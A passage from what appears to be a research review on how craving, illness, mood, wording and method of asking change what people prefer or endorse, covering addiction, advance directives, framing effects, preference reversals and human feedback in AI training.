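Dill and Holton deny that such desires make addicts a different kind of agent. Ordinary appetites come from the same system, which is why people can crave more chocolate while knowing it will make them feel sick. As far as they know, sugar does not raise dopamine directly as drugs do, yet about 90% of rats choose it over cocaine. They think an addict's desire for a drug differs from other appetites in how it arose and usually in how strong it is.

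They also think that craving can interfere at several points before a person acts. It can distort her judgement of what is best, or leave that judgement intact but make it hard to form a matching intention. Even a firm intention can fail because of habit. An alcoholic at dinner with a client may attend only to the taste of gin and judge that another drink is best. If she thinks about her reputation instead, she will probably judge that she should order soda water, but she may still struggle to do so. The same person could therefore be an unwilling addict at one time and undergo a judgement shift at another. This view differs from Holton's 2009 position because it allows craving to alter an addict's judgement as well.

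The evidence that craving biases judgement is weaker than Dill and Holton suggest. They cite the buprenorphine study as an example, but the price patients gave while craving was probably the better forecast. They also say that arousal changed the Berkeley students' judgements of what was morally acceptable, but the study's questions did not cover that.

### Refusing to reopen the question

If temptation corrupts judgement, people need something else to resist it. Holton proposes a resolution, which he analyses as a pair of intentions. A smoker who resolves to quit intends not to smoke, and has a second-order intention not to let the first one be deflected. She keeps the resolution through willpower, by which he means the effort of refusing to reconsider. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* he compares reconsidering to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel how hard the water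 is pushing. She can still safely remind herself of her resolution and her reasons for it, as long as she doesn't treat the matter as open.

In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman (2016) argues that temptation affects the second intention as easily as the first. Suppose a woman who has resolved to avoid doughnuts is tempted by one.

1. The temptation makes it seem to her that she has a reason to eat the doughnut.
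2. An apparent reason for an end is an equally strong apparent reason for the only rational means to it. She can break her resolution and still make sense of her behaviour only if she intends to, so she seems to have a reason to intend to eat the doughnut.
3. She cannot rationally intend both to eat it and not to eat it. She therefore seems to have a reason to give up her original intention, and to reconsider it first.
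4. She also intends not to reconsider, and it would be irrational to reconsider while still intending not to. So she seems to have a reason, as strong as the one she started with, to give up that intention too.

Holton should welcome the first three steps, because they explain why temptation threatens resolutions. But if the fourth is right, the second intention comes under the same pressure as the first and adds no reliable protection. Liberman allows that people sometimes resist anyway, but she sees no reason to expect them to have more willpower for the second intention than for the first.

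The best reply uses Holton's distinction between reminding oneself of a resolution and reconsidering it. Each of Liberman's steps is an inference, and the pressure may not reach the second intention unless the woman follows them through. Holton notes that hardly anyone can obey an instruction not to think of the number two, but most people can easily obey one not to do a long multiplication. Similarly, a smoker may be unable to avoid thinking of a cigarette but able to stop before she works out what the thought means for her resolution. The second intention would then help by cutting the reasoning short, without having to outweigh the temptation.

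Whether people can do this is an empirical question. Walter Mischel found that children waiting for a second cookie did far worse when they could see the cookies, and that those who waited successfully distracted themselves by singing or covering their eyes. That fits the reply, though it also suggests that the best strategy is to need little willpower. Some other evidence for willpower has weakened. Holton drew on ego depletion, the finding that people who exert self-control on one task do worse on the next. Dill and Holton supported it with a meta-analysis of 83 studies. Levy also used to rely on ego depletion, but he says on the Brains Blog that he is no longer confident in it because crucial experiments failed to replicate.

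Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire not to reconsider. People often act against their desires without being irrational, so the fourth step no longer follows. She thinks the desire not to reconsider can outlast the wish to avoid doughnuts because it concerns what kind of agent the woman wants to be. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, replies that temptation makes some reasons more salient than others, and that the wish to be an effective agent may not count for much when the doughnut is in front of her. They disagree about what happens to such a desire under temptation, which norms of rationality can't settle.

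Whether Holton's remedy suits addicts depends on which account of addiction is true. Ferrero points out that if an addict's judgement never changes, refusing to reconsider doesn't help her, because she was never in danger of changing her mind. If Levy is right, she may not notice when to refuse. The woman who agrees to spend an evening with an old friend doesn't think she is reconsidering her abstinence. Levy recommends helping people avoid the cues.

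### Asking during the craving

To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to measure people's second-order attitudes repeatedly as craving rises and falls, including in the hours between deciding to use a drug and taking it. The experiments that Holton, Levy and Dill rely on did not measure these attitudes. Biernacki and colleagues came closer by collecting repeated ratings of craving, but they paired the ratings with bids rather than second-order attitudes.

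Three questions at each prompt might be enough: whether the person thinks using the drug today would be best, whether they want this craving to be what moves them, and whether they would prefer not to have it. If the answers stay the same while craving rises, and the person uses the drug anyway, they are an unwilling addict. If all three answers change before the lapse and change back afterwards, the endorsement itself has oscillated. If only the first two change, the person has made an exception for today while still wishing to be rid of the craving.

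The order of events would help test the explanations. If Holton is right about dissonance, people should expect to give in before they start thinking that giving in is best. If Levy is right, the change should follow contact with cues, and may begin with plans that seem to have nothing to do with drugs. Answers collected only after a lapse would be much less useful, because by then people may be justifying what they did.

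The questions could also make lapses more likely. Asking an abstinent addict whether it would be best to use today invites her to reconsider her resolution, which is how resolutions fail on Holton's view. A study would therefore need a comparison group who rated only their craving, to check whether the extra questions had this effect.

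## Do mood, pain and illness change what people endorse?

Medical research comes closer to that kind of study, because patients often state their wishes before they enter the state they are deciding about. A pregnant woman may write a birth plan, and a healthy person may sign an advance directive, which sets out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Researchers can compare these wishes with what people want in labour, during a depression or near death. Most researchers have recorded preferences between treatments, which are not quite endorsements. The main exceptions are studies of bipolar disorder and dementia in which participants said which of two conflicting wishes ought to count.

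### Labour pain

In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked women at several points before, during and after childbirth how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia. A month before the birth and early in labour, they preferred to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour they preferred to avoid pain, but a month after the birth they again preferred to avoid anaesthesia.

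If the women changed their preference because they learned how much labour hurts, they should have kept the new preference afterwards, unless they had already forgotten the pain. Christensen-Szalanski explained the pattern with a discount function, a rule for how much less an outcome counts the further away it is, so that the pain dominates only when it is close. The hot-cold empathy gap would produce much the same pattern.

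*Survey of the Factors Associated with a Woman's Choice* (Harkins, Carvalho and colleagues, 2010) gives a better idea of how often women depart from their earlier wishes. The researchers surveyed 302 women at a Californian hospital the day after delivery. Ninety-six recalled that before labour they had no desire for an epidural (0 on a scale of 0 to 100), but 53 of them had one. All but one of the women who recalled a desire of 100 received an epidural.

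These figures depend on what the women remembered a day later, and they don't show that pain alone changed anyone's mind. Women whose partners favoured an epidural were much more likely to have one, and Harkins and colleagues suggest that the hospital's staff may have used epidurals as the default response to a difficult labour.

Women who have an epidural seem to approve of it afterwards. *Anesthesia and analgesia-related preferences and outcomes of women who have birth plans* (Pennell, Salo-Coombs and colleagues, 2011) followed 63 women, more than half of whom had asked to avoid an epidural. 65% had one, and over 90% of those said they were pleased, though this includes women who had wanted an epidural all along. The finding is also compatible with Christensen-Szalanski's result, because a woman can be glad of the pain relief she had and still hope to do without it next time.

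*The Ulysses contract in obstetrics* (2013) compares birth plans to Ulysses' arrangement with his crew, who tied him to the mast and ignored his later orders. But it concludes that a woman's clear choice during labour should override her plan, even though labour reduces her capacity to make and communicate decisions.

### The will to live

In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) had cancer patients in palliative care rate their will to live twice a day on a 100 mm line. Of 585 patients admitted, 168 were well enough to take part and agreed to.

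The researchers compared each patient's ratings across four intervals and calculated both the median change and the largest. The median changes were under 10 mm at every interval, so on a typical day a patient's will to live was about the same as the day before, or the month before. The largest changes were another matter:

| Time between ratings | Average of patients' largest changes |
|---|---|
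| 12 hours | 33.1 mm |
| 24 hours | 35.8 mm |
| 7 days | 48.8 mm |
| 30 days | 68.0 mm |

A maximum exaggerates instability somewhat, because it uses each patient's most extreme pair of ratings, even if they made one of them carelessly. But the ratings were also related to how patients felt, and the best predictors were depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and general well-being. According to *Clinical Briefs*, a digest of medical research, the most important predictors changed from depression and anxiety in the early interviews to shortness of breath as death approached.

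Chochinov and colleagues concluded that a wish to die should last before doctors consider acting on it. That would screen out brief wishes, but a patient can have a lasting wish without having thought it through. PsychiatryOnline reported that in a later study by Chochinov and Tataryn, some patients' will to live stayed low throughout, and these patients tended to be anxious and have little social support. The scale also measures the strength of a desire, not whether the patient endorses it, so a patient who marks 20 may be appalled that she no longer wants to live.

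### How stable are treatment wishes?

People's preferences about resuscitation and ventilators are more considered than how much they want to live on a given night, and more stable. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues reviewed 59 studies in which patients gave their preferences about such treatment more than once (*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, 2014). In 17 of the 24 studies with enough data to calculate stability, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same.

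Hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients generally had more stable treatment preferences than older adults without serious illnesses. Wishes to refuse a treatment were more stable than wishes to receive one, and people who had already discussed their future care changed their preferences less. Nine of the studies tested whether preferences changed when patients' health did, and together they showed no consistent relationship.

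Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, in *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, also found stability in a national survey of older Americans.

Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reached the opposite conclusion. They reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

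Much of the disagreement between the two reviews comes from different counting methods. Murali and colleagues classed a patient as unstable if anything changed even once during a study, and they used the highest figure when a study gave several. Researchers in some of the newer studies also questioned patients as many as seven times. Among the 15 best studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. The length of the follow-up made no difference.

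Murali and colleagues think that frequent questioning picks up real changes that would otherwise go unnoticed. But mistaken answers would also make more patients appear to change their minds the more often they were asked. Suppose that patients never change their minds about a yes-or-no question but give the wrong answer one time in ten. If a researcher asks them twice, 18% will appear to have changed their minds. If the researcher asks seven times, 52% will, whether the seven occasions are spread over a month or several years.

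Mistakes can't explain all the changes, because some followed what was happening to the patients. In one of the studies Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift towards valuing quality of life over length. Another linked depression to changes in goals. In a third, distressed patients were more likely to change their minds about where to die, though some came to prefer home and others an institution. In *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer*, a small interview study, 12 of 14 patients in the late phase of their disease changed their goals, compared with 4 of 15 in the early phase. The triggers included new symptoms and the death of a close relative.

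Patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to change their preferences, and some of them may have done so because they learned how ill they were. A patient who stops wanting aggressive treatment after learning that it cannot cure her is responding to a fact, which is different from the instability this report is about. Patients who changed their preferences because they felt hopeless are harder to classify, since hopelessness about a terminal illness can be a distortion or a fair assessment.

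### Everyday mood

The best-known claim about how ordinary moods affect people's judgments of their lives comes from the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. They reported in 1983 that people surveyed by telephone on sunny days were more satisfied with their lives as a whole than people surveyed on rainy days. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first mentioned the weather. Schwarz and Clore inferred that people use their current mood as evidence of how their life is going, and stop doing so once they notice that the mood has another cause.

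A passing mood probably does little to people's judgements of their whole lives. The claim that mood sways these judgements would be troubling if true, because they are considered assessments, but it has not held up well. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless found no reliable effect of weather on life satisfaction in survey answers from about a million Americans. In 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues published nine experimental tests of the claim about mood, with much larger samples than the original study, and found mostly small and inconsistent effects. These studies are no guide to severe depression or mania, which can last for weeks.

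### Authorising treatment in advance

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania and depression, usually with long well periods in between. Some want to use a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract. This is a commitment device in which a person consents, while well, to hospital admission and treatment that they may refuse when ill.

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. They asked whether it is a good idea for a plan that someone made in advance to stay in force while that person is ill, even if they no longer agree with it. Of 932 respondents with a bipolar diagnosis, 77% answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", 13% were neutral and 10% answered no. The question is about endorsement because respondents had to rank their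 own conflicting wishes, not choose a treatment.

The 77% is probably high for people with bipolar disorder in general. Only about 6% of those on the list completed the survey, and they read at the start of the question that some people think such a statement is a good idea. However, many respondents knew what they were agreeing to. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and a third had been detained involuntarily.

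Of the supporters who explained their answer, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One described becoming suicidal in repeated episodes and being grateful after each one to have survived. But this person wrote that whenever the illness returns, the plans come back and "I am convinced they are my true desires". Levy attributes this kind of shift in judgement to addicts. Another supporter agreed with the statement when looking back at their last detention, but recalled having very different views at the time.

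Sixty-five people who rejected the idea gave reasons. About half had practical worries, such as changing their mind while well and forgetting to update the plan. Forty per cent said their thinking when ill can be valid, and the same proportion objected that overruling it would violate their rights or show them too little respect. One wrote that "even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", with a right to make bad decisions. Gergel and colleagues also quote someone who enjoys being manic, gets important things done in that state and does far more damage when depressed. This person feared a psychiatrist would press them to sign up to treatment for both.

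That respondent approves of the mania on reflection, so people do not always disown their ill selves once they are well. A few people also rejected directives without siding with the ill self. They thought that doctors should decide on the basis of current symptoms, and that a plan from the previous year would get in the way.

The survey could not show what the same people would have said during an episode. *Retrospective views of psychiatric inpatients regaining mental capacity* (2009) describes people who had been through one, at the Maudsley Hospital in London. Most of those who regained the capacity to make decisions about treatment approved of what the staff had decided for them, including those whose wishes the staff had overridden. People who did not regain capacity were less likely to approve. This difference could arise because recovery restores good judgement or because approval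 of treatment simply changes with the illness, and the study can't distinguish the two.

Much depends on when a self-binding directive takes effect, because its purpose is to start treatment early, possibly before the person has lost the capacity to refuse. In *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 50 articles on the arguments for and against these directives. They recommend pilot projects with capacity-sensitive directives, together with an assessment of the person's capacity and an independent review.

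### Margo's directive

Unlike people with bipolar disorder, who usually recover and can reconsider what they signed, people with advanced dementia do not recover. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real patient with severe dementia. Bae recounts in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that the medical student who met Margo called her "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier Margo had signed a directive refusing anything but palliative care if she became demented, because she thought a life without self-awareness was not worth having. In his hypothetical, she then develops a fatal but treatable illness.

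Dworkin thought that doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as Margo's enjoyment of her day, from critical interests, which are a person's convictions about what makes their life good as a whole. Margo formed her critical interests while she was able to, and she can no longer replace them. In his view, treating her would therefore give her pleasant days but make her life as a whole worse by her own standards.

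The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She thought doctors should attend to the patient in front of them, who is content and has no use for the convictions she once held. She also doubted that healthy people know enough about living with dementia to make an informed choice. Another argument is that if dementia changes someone's personality enough, the result may be a different person, and nobody can sign a directive for someone else. DeMarco and Lipuma (2016), in *Dementia, Advance Directives, and Discontinuity of Personality*, checked this argument against studies of personality change in dementia. They concluded that the evidence did not support it, although the studies were small and weak.

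*Dementia, Advance Directives, and Second‐Order Volitions* (2026) applies Frankfurt's theory to the dispute and mostly sides with Dworkin, arguing that the earlier wishes should usually prevail, especially if the patient can no longer form second-order volitions and so cannot repudiate her old values. On this view, Margo resembles Frankfurt's wanton. She no longer endorses anything, so her only endorsement on the matter is the old one. The suicidal respondent in the bipolar survey, by contrast, has two sincere endorsements that conflict.

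It is uncertain how many patients this describes. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, even when they have lost track of their life as a whole. If authority comes from judgements of worth, as Watson thought, such a patient may have a new endorsement to weigh against the directive.

### What lay people would do

Philosophers and lawyers have mostly prioritized the wish a person formed with full mental capacity, but Brian Earp and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary people often don't. The researchers described a patient with dementia who lacked the capacity to make medical decisions and whose current wishes conflicted with earlier instructions. The overwhelming majority of participants who thought the patient was still their "true self", meaning who the patient really is deep down, set aside the earlier instructions.

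These participants were deciding for somebody else. In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues extended the experiment to people deciding for themselves. They asked 1,445 Americans to consider a person who loses much of their cognitive ability and then develops an illness that would be fatal without treatment. Some participants said whether they would want treatment themselves, some answered for a close friend, and others read about a stranger's wishes. Participants then watched a 30-second film representing the passage of many years and read that the person, now in their seventies with Alzheimer's, wanted the opposite of what they had earlier preferred.

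| Person with dementia | Earlier wish | Participants who followed the current wish | Participants who saw the true self as intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | No treatment | 78% | 75% |
| Stranger | Treatment | 64% | 59% |
| Friend | No treatment | 77% | 70% |
| Friend | Treatment | 63% | 62% |
| Self | No treatment | 59% | 51% |
| Self | Treatment | 54% | 53% |

The last two rows are close to a meta-choice. Over half of the participants would let their future self with dementia overrule a preference they had stated minutes before. This partly reflects a reluctance to let anyone die of a curable illness, since participants followed the current wish of the person with dementia more often when it was for treatment. But most also accepted a refusal of treatment from someone who had earlier wanted to live.

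Judgements about the true self explain less of this than Earp's result suggests. When the earlier wish was to refuse treatment, participants who thought the patient's true self had survived were more likely to choose treatment, whoever the patient was. When the earlier wish was for treatment, this judgement predicted decisions only if the patient was a stranger. In some cases, participants may also have decided first and judged the true self afterwards, because people who want to honour a request have a reason to see it as authentic.

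Toomey and colleagues also described the patients who now wanted treatment as generally happy and those who now refused it as generally depressed. Participants may therefore have been responding to the patient's mood as much as to the patient's wishes. Including a depressed patient who wanted treatment, or a cheerful one who refused it, would help separate the two.

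## How do wording and the method of asking reverse preferences?

People can reverse a preference when only the question has changed, whereas a woman in labour or a patient with dementia has herself changed since stating her earlier wishes. In a framing effect, people may prefer one treatment when a doctor talks about survival and another when she talks about deaths. In a preference reversal, they may choose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other. Nearly all the research on these effects measures choices, prices and ratings rather than endorsement, but anyone who asks people what they endorse also has to word the question and decide how people should answer it.

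### The disease problem

The best-known framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between these options:

- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one.

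A second group read the same story with different options:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do.

Programs A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D. But 72% of the first group chose the sure option, compared with 22% of the second.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for slightly less than the one before. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) gives a typical later estimate of the curve, in which x has a value of x^0.88. If we take the probabilities at face value, saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. A one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 600^0.88, or about 93, so the sure option is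 better. For deaths, the same formula measures harm. The certain death of 400 people scores 400^0.88, or about 195, and a two-thirds chance that 600 die scores two-thirds of 600^0.88, or about 186, so the gamble is better.

The effect is real but smaller than the original figures suggest. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half the original size. It was statistically significant in 86% of the samples. Kühberger reports an effect of similar size among more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. In an earlier meta-analysis of over 40 studies that used similar choice problems, 63% of people chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as gains and 41% when they were described as losses.

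That 22-point difference means that at least 22% of people would switch with the wording, though most might not. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) gave the same people both versions in turn. Among those who passed a comprehension question, 71% chose the sure option in the first wording and 55% in the second, and about a fifth individually showed a framing effect.

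### Do the two versions mean the same thing?

The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". If so, they are right to prefer the sure option in the first version and avoid it in the second. When Mandel added the word "exactly", the gap between the two versions fell from 32 points to 16, but he had only about 38 people in each group and the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly* (2013), Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. They also report that a colleague who uses "exactly" in his classes gets the effect every year.

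A better-supported objection is that the sure options are described incompletely. The description of Program A omits the 400 people who die, and the description of Program C omits the 200 who live, while both gambles are described with all their outcomes. In several earlier studies, the framing effect disappeared when the sure option mentioned both groups. But most of those studies were small, and DeKay and Dou (2024) found in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions* that about half of the effect remained.

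*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) then repeated that study with 1,697 American adults. Each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows how often people chose the sure option in these studies.

| Study and wording | Described as gains | Described as losses | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
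| Tversky and Kahneman, original | 72% | 22% | 50 |
| Mandel, original | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| Classes described by Simmons and Nelson, with "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| DeKay, standard | 76% | 53% | 24 |
| DeKay, complete | 75% | 65% | 10 |

In DeKay's data, completing the descriptions removes more than half of the effect. Mandel's "at least" reading can't explain the remaining ten points, because a description that accounts for everyone rules out that reading. DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and that "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". A model with this assumption accounted for the remaining gap. DeKay had not planned that analysis, but the model also did well on the earlier data from DeKay and Dou.

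Wording also affects whether people approve of a policy, which is closer to endorsement than a choice between gambles is. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment from 1941 in which 62% of Americans said that their country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said that it should forbid them. They found an effect about three times as large. However, the two questions may not be equivalent, because forbidding a speech suggests a law and a penalty. A person could consistently oppose both allowing such speeches and forbidding them.

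### What a doctor's wording tells a patient

Patients often hear a treatment described in only one of two equivalent ways. McKenzie and colleagues discuss a new treatment for a rare disease. People rate the treatment more highly when they read that 85% of patients survive for at least five years than when they read that 15% die within five years.

McKenzie and Sher have long argued that being swayed by wording is often reasonable, because speakers don't choose their words at random. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. A doctor who talks about survival may be hinting that the treatment is better than the usual one, and listeners notice such hints. In one experiment, some people read that half of patients survived a new treatment, and others read that half died. Those who read about survival were more likely to infer that the old treatment had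 a lower survival rate.

An experiment on basketball tested whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. People rated a player as more valuable if they read that he had made 40% of his shots than if they read that he had missed 60%. A second group read one of these descriptions and guessed how a typical player performs, and those who read about shots made guessed lower. A third group saw the player's record described both ways, along with a guess from someone in the second group. Their ratings differed depending on which description the guesser had read, in much the same way as the first group's. The framing effect was much weaker among people who knew a lot about basketball, who presumably had less need to infer what was typical.

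A patient who changes her mind for this reason has learned something about the treatment, or reasonably believes that she has, so her endorsement isn't unstable in the sense that matters here. But the argument doesn't extend easily to the disease problem. Each version of that problem describes both the sure option and the gamble in terms of lives saved, or both in terms of deaths, and McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established what information people could draw from this wording that would favour one option over the other.

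For the disease problem, they rely instead on the possibility that a person has no complete ranking of the options. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact figure. Someone may also want both to guarantee that some people live and to keep a chance that everyone does, without having decided which matters more. If neither option is better by the person's own standards, choosing a different one under each wording is not a mistake.

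Two such choices can still be a mistake when combined. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Nearly three-quarters took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, which amounts to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% made the opposite choices, which amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so are $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers showed the combined options to another 86 people, all of them chose the better one. McKenzie and colleagues accept that inconsistent choices can be costly in this way, but doubt that such carefully matched pairs are common outside the laboratory.

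### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Preferences can also reverse when the descriptions stay exactly the same and only the form of the answer changes. The standard demonstration uses two bets, one likely to win a little and the other less likely to win a lot:

- Safe bet: a 35/36 chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1.
- Long shot: an 11/36 chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50.

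On average they pay almost the same:

safe bet = (35/36 × $4) − (1/36 × $1) ≈ $3.86

long shot = (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) ≈ $3.85

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot, but put a higher price on the long shot when they value each bet separately. Suppose a woman does this and prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. If she would really be as happy with $5 as with the long shot, and she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, then the safe bet should be worth more than $5 to her. If she acted on her choice and both prices, a trader could sell her the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3.50, leaving her with neither bet and $1.50 less than she started with.

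The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern in 1971. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate it in 1979, partly by having people play for real money, but it persisted. Random errors would not explain why people tend to choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, since errors should produce the opposite reversal about as often. A common explanation is that when people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough for the chance of losing. When they choose between bets, the chance of winning matters more to them.

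Neither answer can be checked against a later experience, unlike the price someone puts on a drug they will take while craving it. The woman knows the odds and the prizes in both tasks. The average payoffs don't show which answer is right either, because they differ by about a cent and she may reasonably care about risk.

### Commitment devices

The method of asking also affects people's stated willingness to limit their own later options, which seemed promising as evidence of endorsement. *How Robust is Commitment Demand?* (Suchy and Toussaert, 2024) compared more than 50 economic studies of commitment devices and found acceptance rates ranging from 11% to 93%. Acceptance tended to be highest when people ranked the options, lower when they chose directly and lowest when they named a price. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies also differed in their participants and in what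 the devices did.

Some people also seem to accept commitments by mistake. In a study that Suchy and Toussaert cite, about half of those who took a contract rewarding them for going to the gym more also took one rewarding them for going less. The same person is unlikely to want both to go more and to go less.

Researchers can separate the effect of the method from ordinary inconsistency only by using several methods on the same people and repeating each one. Suchy and Toussaert planned such an experiment with people who were trying to follow a diet. Participants would see seven versions of a food-ordering site, some of which left out certain kinds of meal. They would rank the versions, price them and choose between pairs, doing each task twice. If a person's two rankings agree with each other but not with her prices, the method probably caused the difference. If her two rankings disagree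 with each other, the difference between her rankings and prices may be ordinary inconsistency.

### Ratings and comparisons in AI training

Developers face the same choice of method in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge an AI system's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people would prefer. Developers usually ask which of two answers is better instead of asking for ratings. One reason, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that the same person may rate the same answer differently depending on their mood.

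The same person's ratings can vary a good deal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. The researchers picked out pairs of requests they judged equivalent despite different wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But nobody in this dataset rated an identical request twice, so the wording may not explain some of the differences. In another dataset, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

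Comparisons avoid the need for a consistent scale. Developers use them to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the formula that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

so only the difference between the scores matters. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that this relies on a strong assumption, that a single reward determines what people prefer.

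The two bets show what can go wrong if that assumption is false. Suppose the woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot seven times out of ten. A system that learns from her choices will score the safe bet about 0.85 higher than the long shot, the difference at which the formula gives P = 0.7. A system that learns from her prices will rank the long shot first. Finding out whether people's ratings and comparisons of AI answers conflict in the same way requires asking the same people in both formats. If they do conflict, collecting more comparisons will make a system that learns from them more certain of its ranking without revealing that the ratings imply the opposite.

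## Do people's answers agree once they think again?

The woman who chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot may not have noticed that her answers conflict. A researcher could show her both and ask which one she stands by. If Frankfurt's analogy with arithmetic holds, she should settle on one answer and give it again the next time she checks.

Most experiments of this kind use lotteries, so they measure revised choices. A few also ask whether people approve of a general rule for choosing, which is closer to endorsement.

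### Savage changes his mind

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais put two problems to the statistician Leonard Savage. A common version goes like this:

- First problem: $1 million for certain, or a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- Second problem: an 11% chance of $1 million, or a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first problem and the chance of $5 million in the second. Savage did too, although this broke an axiom of his own theory of rational choice. Suppose a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize. Whichever option a person takes, 89 of the tickets pay $1 million in the first problem and nothing in the second. The other 11 offer the same choice in both problems, between $1 million on all of them and $5 million on ten with nothing on the last. Savage's axiom, a version of what economists call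 independence, implies that tickets which pay the same either way should not affect the decision, so a person should take the chance of $5 million in both problems or in neither.

Savage thought it over, changed one of his answers and concluded that he had corrected an error. Allais thought a prudent person could reasonably keep both answers, because certainty has value and only the first problem offers it.

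If Savage's reaction is typical, other people should follow him once they understand the argument. Mongin (2019) recounts the early attempts to test this. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon had business people make choices like these, read a defence of each position and then discuss them in an interview. They moved towards the axiom, but an interviewer who means only to clarify an argument can easily persuade people of it.

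In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used a second round of choices instead of an interview. Participants who had followed the axiom read an argument in the style of Allais, and those who had broken it read one in the style of Savage. When they chose again, 17 of the 29 chose as Allais would have, so understanding the case for the axiom evidently doesn't persuade everyone to follow it. The sample was very small and no money was at stake, but the pattern has since recurred in a larger experiment with real payments.

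Slovic and Tversky then reversed the order, asking different people to rate the two arguments before making any choices. These people tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but most of their choices followed Savage. Rating an argument is closer to endorsement than choosing a lottery is, so they seem to have approved of one principle and acted on the other. It is also an odd lapse, because they broke the less orthodox rule to follow the textbook one. Mongin says Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two experiments and drew no conclusion from them.

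### Showing students their own conflicts

According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of studies since 2010 have tried to establish whether people break such axioms by mistake or on purpose. One of the most thorough is *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020, revised 2021), in which Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments. Each outcome was stated as the amount they would have to live on every year from age 65. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them came back and repeated the task.

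The students made 37 choices among a few investment plans, which appeared in seven formats. For example, one format might show two 50% chances in succession where another showed a single 25% chance. If a student chose differently in two formats, they later saw both answers on the computer and were asked whether the situations were different enough to justify the different choices. Students who thought the answers should match could say which one they preferred. They could also change their minds and keep both answers, or swap both.

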